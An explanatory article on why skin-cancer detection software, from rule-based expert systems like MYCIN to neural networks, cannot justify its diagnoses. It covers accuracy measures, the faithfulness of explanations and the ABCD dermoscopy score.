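# Why skin-cancer detection systems cannot explain their diagnoses: expert systems, neural networks and the search for explanations

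## What is a black box in skin-cancer diagnosis?

Skin-cancer detection systems are computer programs that use a photograph or description of a mark on the skin to classify it, usually as likely or unlikely to be cancer. The two main kinds are expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled pictures. Either kind can be right most of the time and still be a black box, meaning that it gives a doctor or patient no usable reason for its result.

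The most important cancer here is melanoma, which grows from the skin's pigment cells. Only a minority of skin tumours are melanomas, but they cause more than three-quarters of skin-cancer deaths. De Giorgi, Cecchi and colleagues (2026), in *Melanoma Detection in Pigmented Lesions ≤ 6 mm Selected for Excision*, report about 331,700 new cases and 58,700 deaths worldwide each year. A melanoma can look very much like a nevus, the ordinary harmless mole. Doctors call either one a lesion until they know which it is.

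### From a changing mole to a diagnosis

Suppose a woman notices that a mole on her calf has darkened and spread over a few months. She sees her general practitioner (GP), who asks how long she has had it and what has changed. The GP may use the ABCDE checklist: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, diameter over 6 millimetres, and evolution (change over time). Even with the checklist, the decision is difficult. Odd-looking moles are common and melanoma is rare, as Cancer Research UK's *Referral to a melanoma skin cancer specialist* points out, and sometimes the GP will ask the patient to wait and watch the mole.

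This GP refers her to a dermatologist, who examines the mole by dermoscopy, using an illuminated magnifying lens that shows structures the naked eye misses. The dermatologist also considers information that a picture of the mole doesn't contain, such as her medical history, medicines, number of other moles and sun exposure. If the dermatologist still suspects cancer, she has an excision biopsy, in which a surgeon numbs the skin and cuts out the whole mole, and a pathologist studies the tissue under a microscope. Cancer Research UK's *Removing your mole (excision biopsy)* describes this as the only way to know for certain. Results take about two weeks, according to the NHS's *Tests and next steps for melanoma skin cancer*. If they show melanoma, she will usually have further surgery, scans and tests of her lymph nodes.

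Detection programs are mostly meant for use before any tissue is removed, when someone has to decide from a lesion's appearance whether to cut it out. A wrong decision can mean removing a harmless lesion or leaving a cancer in place.

A missed melanoma has time to spread. The American Cancer Society's *Survival Rates for Melanoma Skin Cancer* gives five-year relative survival, which compares patients with similar people who do not have the disease. For Americans diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, it was above 99% if the cancer had not spread, 76% if it had reached nearby structures or lymph nodes, and 36% if it had reached distant parts of the body. These figures probably overstate the benefit of early detection somewhat. De Giorgi and colleagues note that diagnoses rose for years while deaths stayed largely flat until newer drugs arrived, so some of the melanomas that doctors catch early might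 never have done harm. The gap in survival is still wide enough to explain why doctors cut out growths they are unsure about.

A needless excision does less harm than a missed melanoma, but it happens far more often. The patient is left with a scar after some weeks of believing she might have cancer, and *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background* adds the risks of infection, poor wound healing and nerve damage. In Florence, De Giorgi and colleagues followed up 2,240 lesions that surgeons removed over two years because dermatologists suspected melanoma. Pathologists confirmed 609 melanomas, or one for every 3.7 excisions. Among lesions of 6 millimetres or less, the figure was one in 7.6. The Florence doctors worked at a specialist centre. For doctors who are not dermatologists, *Automated decision support in melanocytic lesion management* cites figures between roughly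 20 and 30 benign lesions removed per melanoma. The Florence study covered only removed lesions, so the number of melanomas its doctors left in place is unknown.

### Two ways of turning a lesion into a verdict

An expert system consists of a store of if-then rules, which its builders collected from human specialists, and a component that applies those rules to the facts of a case. The classic medical example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed infectious diseases and recommended treatment. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes how a MYCIN user could type "HOW" to see the rules that had led to a conclusion. A rule for moles might raise the suspicion of melanoma if the lesion is asymmetrical and shows four or more colours. In the simplest design, the doctor supplies the facts by looking at the mole and typing in what she sees.

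A neural network learns to classify skin images from labelled examples, without diagnostic rules written by people. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts. Goyal and Yap (2019), writing for the dermatology reference site DermNet, describe the steps. Developers feed the program images, each labelled with an expert's diagnosis or the pathologist's finding. Layers of filters turn each image into maps of its features, and a final stage learns which patterns in those maps go with which label. The trained network is a classifier, which assigns a new skin image to one of several categories, such as melanoma or nevus.

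### How doctors score such programs

Missing a cancer and flagging a harmless lesion do different amounts of harm, so researchers count these errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a program flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears. Here are invented counts for a trial on 1,000 lesions, 50 of them melanomas.

| | Melanoma | Harmless lesion |
|---|---|---|
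| Program flags it | 45 | 190 |
| Program clears it | 5 | 760 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

Sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is 760 out of 950, or 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 85%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when cancers are rare. A program that cleared every one of these 1,000 lesions would have an accuracy of 95%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Even a flagged lesion is probably not a melanoma, since only 45 of the 235 lesions the program flags are melanomas, fewer than one in five.

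Balanced accuracy also has a limitation, because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. If the developers lower the program's alarm threshold so that it catches 49 melanomas and clears only 665 harmless lesions, its balanced accuracy falls to 84%. But the program now catches cancer in four more patients, with 95 extra false alarms, and a doctor could reasonably prefer it despite the lower score.

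### What makes a system a black box

A program can have excellent scores on all of these measures and still be a black box. In *Demystifying a part of the Wild West of healthcare AI*, Wadden (2021) writes that people know what goes into such a system and what comes out, and perhaps its basic architecture, but cannot examine or explain its inner workings. Wadden, a philosopher, surveyed the literature and found that some writers reserve the term for systems that experts cannot understand. Others apply it to any system that non-experts such as clinicians and patients cannot understand, and many never say which group they mean.

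According to Wadden, quoted in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022), the black box problem arises whenever neither the patient nor "those involved in the patient's care" can at present understand why the program made its decision, because they cannot understand the system itself. So the people who rely on a black box can see its inputs and outputs, but cannot understand why it produced a particular output.

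Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, treats opacity, the property of being a black box, as a relation between a person and a system. He traces the idea to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who in 2009 called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. Opacity also depends on the question. An engineer can look up which rule an expert system applied, but the woman with the mole may not be able to find out from the same program why anyone should believe that rule.

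Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use the term more narrowly, for algorithms that no human or group of humans can survey, and contrast these with programs that follow well-understood rules. Their definition would exclude most expert systems. Wadden's wider definition suits the clinic better, because it does not help a patient that an engineer in another city could follow the program. Taken literally, though, it also makes much routine laboratory equipment a black box, since few patients understand that either. Müller offers a sensible limit: people ask each other for some justification, not full transparency, and they ask for more when the stakes are higher.

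### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

Durán and Jongsma adopt Burrell's 2016 distinction between three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a reader's lack of technical training, and the complexity and scale of machine learning. The distinction is useful because these sources have different remedies.

A mole-checking program may be a black box only because the company that sells it refuses to publish how it works. In that case disclosure would solve the problem, and the program may turn out to be quite simple. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from the American courts, where judges use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A public model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts this equally well.

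A system can be opaque only because the reader lacks training. A dermatologist who cannot read code may be unable to understand even a published rule base, but a course or a colleague can help.

Neither remedy removes the opacity that comes from complexity. Durán and Jongsma ask the reader to imagine halting a running algorithm at an arbitrary point. No human could explain its state at that moment, reconstruct how it got there or predict what it would do next, because human memory is small and human calculation slow. One of their examples is a program that detects skin cancer accurately. A physician may well be able to check its diagnosis but cannot explain how the program reached it. Even if the maker of a secret neural network published every weight, a dermatologist could not explain its diagnosis from those millions of numbers.

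### Four things a doctor may mean by "why?"

Say a program flags the mole on the woman's calf, and her dermatologist asks why. She could be asking for any of four things.

Someone who asks for an explanation may want a trace, a record of the steps by which the program reached its output. The expert system MYCIN gave this kind of answer when a user typed "HOW". A computer could also produce a trace of a neural network by logging every multiplication, but no one could learn anything useful from reading it.

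Or she may want to know which feature of the mole decided the diagnosis. It might be a hazy blue-white area, which dermatologists call a blue-whitish veil, without which the program would have cleared the lesion. Lacave and Díez say that an explanation tool should be able to work out what the system would have concluded if the findings had been different.

Third, she may accept all this and want a justification, a reason why a blue-whitish veil should count towards melanoma at all. That reason has to come from outside the record of the case, from pathology or from studies of how often such lesions turn out to be cancer. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a reasoner arrived at a judgement, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement a good one. They complain that work on explainable AI rarely separates the two and, when it does,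 favours explanation.

Finally, she may only want evidence that the system is usually right, such as its sensitivity and specificity on thousands of lesions like this one. Durán and Jongsma argue that such evidence can justify believing a result even when nobody can follow the algorithm's steps, but that it does not by itself justify acting on the result. It also does not explain the system's diagnosis of this particular mole.

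In practice, a program may offer one of these answers without another. It may have a good record but no readable trace, or a perfect trace of a bad rule. Some old evidence suggests that users care which one they get. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, gave twenty practising auditors the output of a simulated expert system with three types of explanation: traces, justifications, and accounts of the system's overall strategy. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. The experiment was small, and it measured acceptance rather than whether decisions improved. Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to fields where judgements have serious consequences and nobody can readily check them. Skin-cancer diagnosis fits that description only in part, because biopsies check the diagnosis of moles that surgeons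 remove, but not of those left in place.

### Explaining afterwards, or building something readable

Developers can try to explain a system's diagnoses in two ways. They can add a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces after an opaque system has given its output. This may be a simpler model that imitates the system, a similar case on record, or a heat map, which is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that the method identifies as influencing the diagnosis. Or they can use an inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, whose own computation a person can read as its explanation.

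Rudin prefers the second route and argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly would be equal to it and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions can be wrong about how the model makes them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Since race correlates with both in the data, a second model could closely imitate those predictions by using race, and it would be a false explanation of the first.

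The explanation in that example lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the system computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They imagine a tool that highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's output. The tool marks random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because highlighted punctuation would alert them to possible errors, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier worked. A doctor's approval of an explanation, or an improvement in her decisions, therefore doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful.

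Jacovi and Goldberg are also wary of the label "inherently interpretable", which they regard as a claim that needs testing. They point to attention mechanisms, parts of a network that assign weights to its inputs. Some researchers took these mechanisms to be readable explanations until others cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is unreasonable to demand perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies and so will fail on some inputs. The practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of case, which remains difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on systems that process text, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can test it only through proxies, and the results may differ between tasks and models.

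A faithful explanation also answers only some of the dermatologist's questions. Photographers often lay a ruler beside a suspicious mole. If a network had learned to flag moles because of the ruler, a perfectly faithful explanation would identify the ruler as the deciding feature, but this would not give her a justification for cutting.

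## Why can readable rules fail to explain a diagnosis?

Anyone can read an expert system's rules and the record of which ones it applied. Stanford's MYCIN is the best-documented test of whether that is enough to explain a diagnosis. Its builders wanted doctors to be able to question its advice. One of them, William Clancey, later tried to use its answers to teach medical students and found that they helped surprisingly little.

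### How MYCIN answered "why?"

MYCIN used backward chaining: it started from a question and worked back to the facts needed to answer it. To decide which organism was causing a patient's meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, the program looked up every rule that could be used to identify one. It then looked up the rules that could show whether the conditions of those rules were met, and so on. When it needed a fact that only the doctor could supply, it printed a question.

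Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, takes as his main example Rule 543, the "steroids rule". Slightly shortened, it runs:

- **If** the infection is meningitis,
- and only circumstantial evidence is available,
- and the infection is bacterial,
- and the patient is taking corticosteroids,
- **then** the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

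Corticosteroids are drugs that weaken the immune response. The decimals are certainty factors, which express how strongly the rule supports each organism.

In Clancey's sample consultation, MYCIN prints a question about whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed, along with the rule connecting the two. The doctor types WHY again, and the next rule shows that immunosuppression helps determine whether Smith has received corticosteroids. A third WHY brings up Rule 543. The printout gives the rule's number, the three conditions already established, the one still open, and the organisms the rule would suggest if that condition were met, with their certainty factors. The doctor answers no, so MYCIN concludes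 that Smith has not had steroids and drops the rule.

HOW works in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its grounds. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) shows a doctor asking how the program established one property of a bacterium. The program names the rule responsible and its certainty factor. If the doctor entered the fact herself, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question. Both commands use a stored record, the history tree, which has an entry for every goal the program pursued. Each entry shows which rules succeeded and, where a rule failed, which condition caused the failure.

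The doctor gets a complete trace of goals, rules, facts and numbers, but no reason why steroid use is evidence of an *E. coli* infection. Clancey explains that steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can start an infection. MYCIN contained no such statement, and its knowledge base did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The origin of the commands helps explain the omission. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's history, the explanation facility began as a debugging aid that displayed the current rule in programming code. The team realised that an English translation would also be useful to doctors, and a later member, Randall Davis, expanded the facility into WHY and HOW. Davis acknowledged that MYCIN could interpret "why?" only as a request for the rule that required the information.

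### The rule about tetracycline

Clancey had noticed the problem within months of joining the project. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about one of the program's rules, which was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug builds up in developing bones and can blacken the child's permanent teeth.

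This usually does no harm, since the program withholds the drug from a six-year-old whether or not anybody knows why, but it can cause trouble in unusual cases. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in a difficult case because they can reason about what justifies it. A doctor who knows that the drug can stain a child's teeth might still give it to a child who has a life-threatening infection and no other suitable drug, but a doctor who has only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would stain the child's teeth or kill the child. Similarly, a dermatologist can't learn from a rule that scores a mole by counting its colours why the number of colours matters.

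Clancey went through MYCIN's rules and found that they rest on four kinds of justification.

| Basis of the rule | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, anaerobic, rod-shaped organism may be *Bacteroides* | The typical properties of that group of bacteria |
| Cause | A patient on steroids may have meningitis from *E. coli* | An account of how one leads to the other |
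| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge |
| Definition | A drug that the patient took by mouth and absorbed poorly was not given "adequately" | The meaning of "adequately" |

If a rule states a definition, a world fact or an identifying property, a doctor needs to be told little more than which of these it is. A causal rule needs much more explanation because it rests on a whole disease process. MYCIN stored all four kinds in the same if-then form, without labels, so it could not determine which kind of explanation a rule needed.

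It is also unclear how much of the causal story an explanation should tell. Clancey expands the tetracycline rule into a chain: the drug binds in growing bone, the teeth discolour, this is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should not prescribe it. Someone could still ask how the drug binds, and a few more such questions lead to the theory of chemical bonds. He suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already accept, for example that a child shouldn't have black teeth.

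How far an explanation needs to go depends on the reader. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a small prototype that adjusted its explanations to the user. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and each medical concept had a complexity rating. A user at level 3 who asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones got a short answer about raised calcium in the blood. A user at level 7 who asked about bone breakdown got an answer about particular cells and a chemical messenger. But the system's builders had to assign the complexity ratings by hand, and wherever they stopped breaking a mechanism into steps, they had to write a brief justification.

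### Asking the experts for their reasons

Clancey found that when MYCIN's builders asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians "very often can't explain why they are correct". Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. This observation comes from people building a program, and there is no count of how many physicians or rules it covers. If it is right, careful interviewing would not have been enough to recover the reasons missing from MYCIN's rules, because the experts were not thinking about those reasons when they used the rules.

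According to Clancey, experienced doctors skip the intermediate steps because those steps hardly ever change. Tetracycline affects growing bone in the same way in every child, so a doctor can go straight from the child's age to the choice of drug.

The justification for a rule can also be wrong. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biological research had discredited that explanation by the time Clancey wrote, but it was still a good way to remember the rule. A program that stored this justification would give doctors a convincing but false answer.

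### An order that may mean nothing

A doctor watching MYCIN would also see a series of questions and might wonder about their order. In one of Clancey's excerpts, the program prints questions about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection caught in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen and burns. A doctor who asked questions in that order would presumably have a hypothesis in mind.

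When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them all in numerical order. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and Rule 543 concerns steroids, so MYCIN considered alcoholism first. The people who wrote the rules had not chosen this order, which Clancey calls "completely arbitrary".

The order of conditions within a rule, however, often did have a purpose. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, so that the doctor does not have to answer a pointless question about a child's drinking. Many rules establish that the patient has meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial, moving from the general disease to the specific one. This is sensible medical strategy, but the rules' authors did not record it as strategy. The program treated the age condition like any other, and a doctor reading the trace could not tell whether the order was deliberate or arbitrary.

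### What does a certainty factor of 0.7 mean?

The certainty factors might seem to make up for some of this, since they at least show how much each rule contributed. Rule 543 gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4. Suppose another rule also applies and gives it 0.5. MYCIN combines two positive factors, X and Y, by the formula X + Y(1 − X):

0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

Rule 543 covers 0.4 of the distance to certainty, and the other rule covers half of the remaining 0.6. The order of the rules doesn't change the result, which never exceeds 1.

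A doctor who sees 0.7 beside *E. coli* will probably misread it as a 70% chance. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) explains that a certainty factor measures a change in belief, so what it implies depends on how likely the organism was to begin with. When Heckerman translates the factors into ordinary probability, a factor of 0.7 multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. This would raise a 1% chance of *E. coli* to about 3%, and a 50% chance to about 77%.

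Even this translation is a later correction. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them, and proposes a new definition that fits the formulas.

The arithmetic also assumes that the two rules supply separate evidence. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands have died in the Chernobyl disaster are much less convincing if all three came from one source, but the certainty-factor formula counts them in full either way. MYCIN could make the same mistake. It had one rule that treated steroids as evidence of *E. coli* and another that treated a low white-cell count as evidence of it, both because they indicate a weakened immune system. Combining the two rules may count much of the same evidence twice.

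The factors did not always measure likelihood, either. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter by MYCIN's developers, explains that most of them mix probability with harms and benefits. For burned patients, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A high number could therefore mean that an organism was likely or that it was dangerous to miss. A dermatologist deciding whether to cut out a mole would want to know which meaning applied. A low number could also mean two things: a weak association or the author's doubts about the rule itself.

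The team knew about many of these faults early. In January 1976 Edward Shortliffe, who had led the design of MYCIN, described five alternative models in an internal memo and argued that one deserved serious consideration. The team never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mainly because the program's decisions were already so good.

### Good advice, and what doctors wanted with it

A blinded trial supported the team's confidence. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten difficult meningitis cases selected by a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods. It compared ten prescriptions for each case: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient actually received, and the choices of five Stanford infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing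 who had written them or that one came from a computer.

The specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 52 times out of 80, or 65%. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, with a range from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, but two faculty members each failed once.

The trial had only ten cases, and MYCIN beat the best faculty member by just two ratings out of 80. This shows that the program was about as good as the Stanford specialists on written case summaries, but not whether it was better. The trial also did not test MYCIN's explanations, because the evaluators saw only the prescriptions. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four evaluators chose the same treatment, while the other four wanted to add a second antibiotic and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. A doctor faced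 with this disagreement would have good cause to ask for the reasons behind MYCIN's choice, which its score could not explain.

Doctors at the time wanted explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second from last, at −0.45.

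The survey doesn't establish that doctors valued explanation above accuracy. Doctors answered a question about never making an error, which most physicians would consider an unreasonable standard for anyone, but none about being right as often as a specialist. The sample also leaned towards doctors who were curious about medical computing. Eighty-five of the 146 had signed up for a course on the subject, and the other 61 were those who replied (41%) out of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. Most respondents had never used the systems they were rating.

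The questionnaire also did not separate a trace from a justification. Better evidence on that point, though informal, comes from Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983). In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug, and recorded the questions they asked aloud. Some wanted to know how the program had calculated a figure, which a trace could show. Others did not understand a question on the screen. Still others wanted a justification. One person, for example, asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

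### Writing down the missing knowledge

Swartout compares an ordinary expert system to a recipe. A cook can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for, because whoever wrote the recipe used that knowledge but left it out. Programmers also leave out the knowledge they used to write a program, so the original digitalis program could report that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, but not why calcium mattered.

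His solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program itself and recorded how it did so. It started with medical facts, for instance that low potassium in the blood makes the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, and that digitalis does the same. It also had general principles of treatment, for instance that a doctor should give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. XPLAIN matched this principle to the facts, identified low potassium as such a condition, and wrote an instruction to reduce the digitalis dose when potassium was low. When a user later typed "why?" in response to a question about potassium, the system could retrace that match and print the causal reason for asking.

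The exercise exposed a mistake in the old program, which treated myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis and reduced the dose accordingly. Swartout tried to derive this step from the medical facts and could not. He went back to the literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The program should instead have adjusted its calculation of how fast the drug leaves the body. Its trace had accurately recorded the faulty step, including the factor of 0.67 by which it reduced the dose, but a user could have read that trace many times without finding anything wrong.

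Clancey's answer was NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN that dealt mainly with the problem of order. It stored the hierarchy of diseases separately from the strategy for searching it. The strategy was written in general terms, such as considering common causes before unusual ones, so the program could relate a question to a plan of diagnosis. Clancey also wrote a demonstration program that connected MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

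This took a lot of work and left gaps. Swartout had to devise a way of representing the medical facts and principles before XPLAIN could write anything, and he rebuilt only major portions of the digitalis program. He had not yet rebuilt the parts that judged whether the patient was improving and modelled how the body clears the drug. Where the advice required a number, a developer typed it in, so XPLAIN could justify lowering the dose for high calcium but had no derivation for the factor of 0.8 it applied. Users also had to trust XPLAIN's medical facts, because it used them to justify the program's steps but offered no support for the facts themselves.

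A fuller account of a disease does not necessarily lead to better diagnosis. Clancey warned that a student who always reasons from the underlying mechanism will be slow, and that doctors often cannot observe its intermediate steps. They usually work out how an organism entered the body after identifying it.

By 1993 Clancey had become more doubtful. He conceded that he had been wrong to treat a justification as an objective record of why a rule is true, because people can construct any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. He also saw a practical drawback to making everything explicit. NEOMYCIN's general strategy was to ask broad questions before narrow ones. If its designers replaced that strategy with the exact conditions that make it useful, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare, the program would need information on how rare each finding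 is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It might then fail to use the strategy in cases where it would have helped.

Clancey also gave up the idea that a program can be a "glass box" in itself. He came to think that whether it is one depends on how its design fits the practices of the people who use it, which is close to Müller's view that opacity is a relation between a person and a system. But he still thought his original analysis was right to separate a program's medical knowledge, the way it organises that knowledge and its strategy for using it. He wrote that if he were starting again, he would give students MYCIN and challenge them to find cases where it failed and explain why.

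### What a trace is still good for

Despite these faults, MYCIN's printout could help a doctor trace and correct mistakes. If the program had gone wrong because she mistyped a laboratory result, she could use HOW to trace the error to her own answer. If Rule 543 had failed, she could find out which of its conditions had not been met. If she disagreed with a rule, she could take it to a specialist, who could correct or remove it. The team's specialists and programmers found the explanations useful for this kind of repair.

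Such a trace depends on the program having steps that correspond to medical ideas. A doctor can check and argue about the statement "The patient is receiving corticosteroids", even when the program cannot explain why it matters. A log of a neural network's multiplications contains no medical statements for her to check.

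## What could the early skin-cancer programs tell a doctor?

Dermatologists can score a mole by hand, using a lens and the ABCD rule of dermoscopy. The score combines asymmetry, border, colour and differential structures, which are patterns in the pigment such as dots and streaks. The rule differs from the ABCDE checklist that GPs use with the naked eye. Some early computer programs calculated the ABCD score and others automated similar judgements, so the hand calculation is a useful way to test how much a fully visible calculation can explain.

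### A score anyone can add up

Stolz and Kunz, in *ABCD rule*, explain how to count each item. To judge asymmetry, the doctor divides the mole with two lines at right angles, placed to make it look as symmetrical as possible. She gives one point for each line across which the outline, colours or structures fail to match. For the border, she divides the mole into eight segments and counts those where the pigment stops abruptly. She then counts how many of six colours she can see (white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black) and how many of five structures (pigment network, structureless areas, streaks, dots and globules). The score is:

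1.3 × asymmetry + 0.1 × border + 0.5 × colours + 0.5 × structures

A lesion with a total above 5.45 counts as malignant, and one with a total below 4.75 counts as benign. A lesion in between is suspicious, and the doctor should remove it or watch it closely.

Suppose two dermatologists score the mole on the woman's calf. They agree about its symmetry and border, but the first counts four colours and the second counts only three, because the second sees two shades of brown as one. The first also counts dots as a structure. The second doesn't, because the rule requires more than two dots and the second finds only two.

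| | Weight | First count | Points | Second count | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Border | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Colours | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Structures | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 5.7 | | 4.7 |

The mole is malignant by the first count and benign by the second. The suspicious band is 0.7 wide, so two half-point disagreements can move a total from one side of it to the other. One disagreement about asymmetry can do the same. If the first dermatologist had found the mole symmetrical, her total would have been 4.4.

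Every step of the sum is visible, so the two dermatologists can find exactly where they differ, look again at the browns and the dots, and work out what the score would have been with other findings. But they cannot use the arithmetic to decide whether two browns count as one colour, or to explain why asymmetry should earn 1.3 points and an abrupt edge only 0.1.

### Where the weights came from

The weights came from an earlier statistical analysis of 31 features in 157 patients, which Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues describe in *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy* (1994). The analysis identified the four features that mattered most and calculated how heavily to count each. So asymmetry has a weight of 1.3 because that number helped to separate melanomas from nevi in those patients.

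There is also some medical explanation for colour. According to Stolz and Kunz, the browns, black and blue-grey reflect pigment at different depths in the skin; white marks areas where the lesion has faded (regression); and red reflects inflammation or new blood vessels. This gives a doctor some idea of why colours matter, but not of why white and light brown add the same half point to the score.

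The weights also depend on the cases used to choose them. In *Diagnosing Skin Melanoma*, Hippe, Bajcar and colleagues (2003) searched for the weights that gave the fewest wrong diagnoses in a Polish collection of lesions. The best weight for asymmetry was 0.6 with 276 cases, but with 410 cases it was 0.9 or 1.3, depending on how the software grouped the values. On the larger collection, the new weights did no better than the original ones. If quite different weights work about equally well, a doctor can't assume that 1.3 reflects how much asymmetry matters in melanoma.

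The main reason to trust the rule is therefore its record. Nachbar and colleagues scored 172 moles and melanomas before surgeons removed them. Of the 69 melanomas, 64 scored above 5.45 (93%), and 93 of the 103 moles scored below it (90%). The clinic's doctors, who in most cases used a dermoscope without the rule, had recognised 58 of the melanomas (84%). All five melanomas that the rule missed fell in the suspicious band, so a doctor who removed suspicious lesions would have caught them too.

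The study gives weaker support for the lower threshold. The team advised removal only for lesions that scored 4.75 or more, and included lower-scoring moles only if the patient had asked for their removal. As in the Florence study, the number of melanomas among the moles left in place is unknown.

Two of the five missed cancers were nodular melanomas, and Nachbar and colleagues suggest that the lens could not light up structures that deep in the skin. They looked again at the pictures of the other three and still found no signs of melanoma. In such a case a doctor could check every step of the sum, find no error and still have the wrong diagnosis.

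Stolz and Kunz list other exceptions. The rule is unreliable on the face, palms, soles and mucous membranes, and several kinds of harmless mole often score too high. For those moles, they consider a trained doctor's overall impression better than the score. But a doctor has to know the exceptions, because a total of 5.7 doesn't show whether the mole is one of them. Experienced doctors may also not need the rule. *Reevaluation of the ABCD rule for epiluminescence microscopy* (1999) tested dermatologists, from novices to experts, on 250 images with and without the score. The score improved the diagnoses of the less experienced ones and made no difference to the rest.

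### Programs that relied on the doctor's eyes

The simplest way to computerise such a rule is to have the doctor examine the lesion and enter the findings, as Hippe and colleagues did. Their programs took in 13 facts about a lesion: its asymmetry, its border count, and the presence or absence of each of the six colours and five structures. The software calculated the ABCD score as a fourteenth fact, then classified the lesion as a benign nevus, blue nevus, suspicious nevus or melanoma. A doctor could read its if-then rules, but a learning program had derived them from the 410 cases, so there was no expert to ask for the reasons behind them.

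These rules got about 14% of cases wrong without the score and about 4% wrong with it. The score adds no information to the other 13 facts, so the improvement apparently came from the weighted sum, which the learned rules could not easily reproduce. The 4% may make the score look more useful than it is, though, because "suspicious" is also the name of one of the score's bands.

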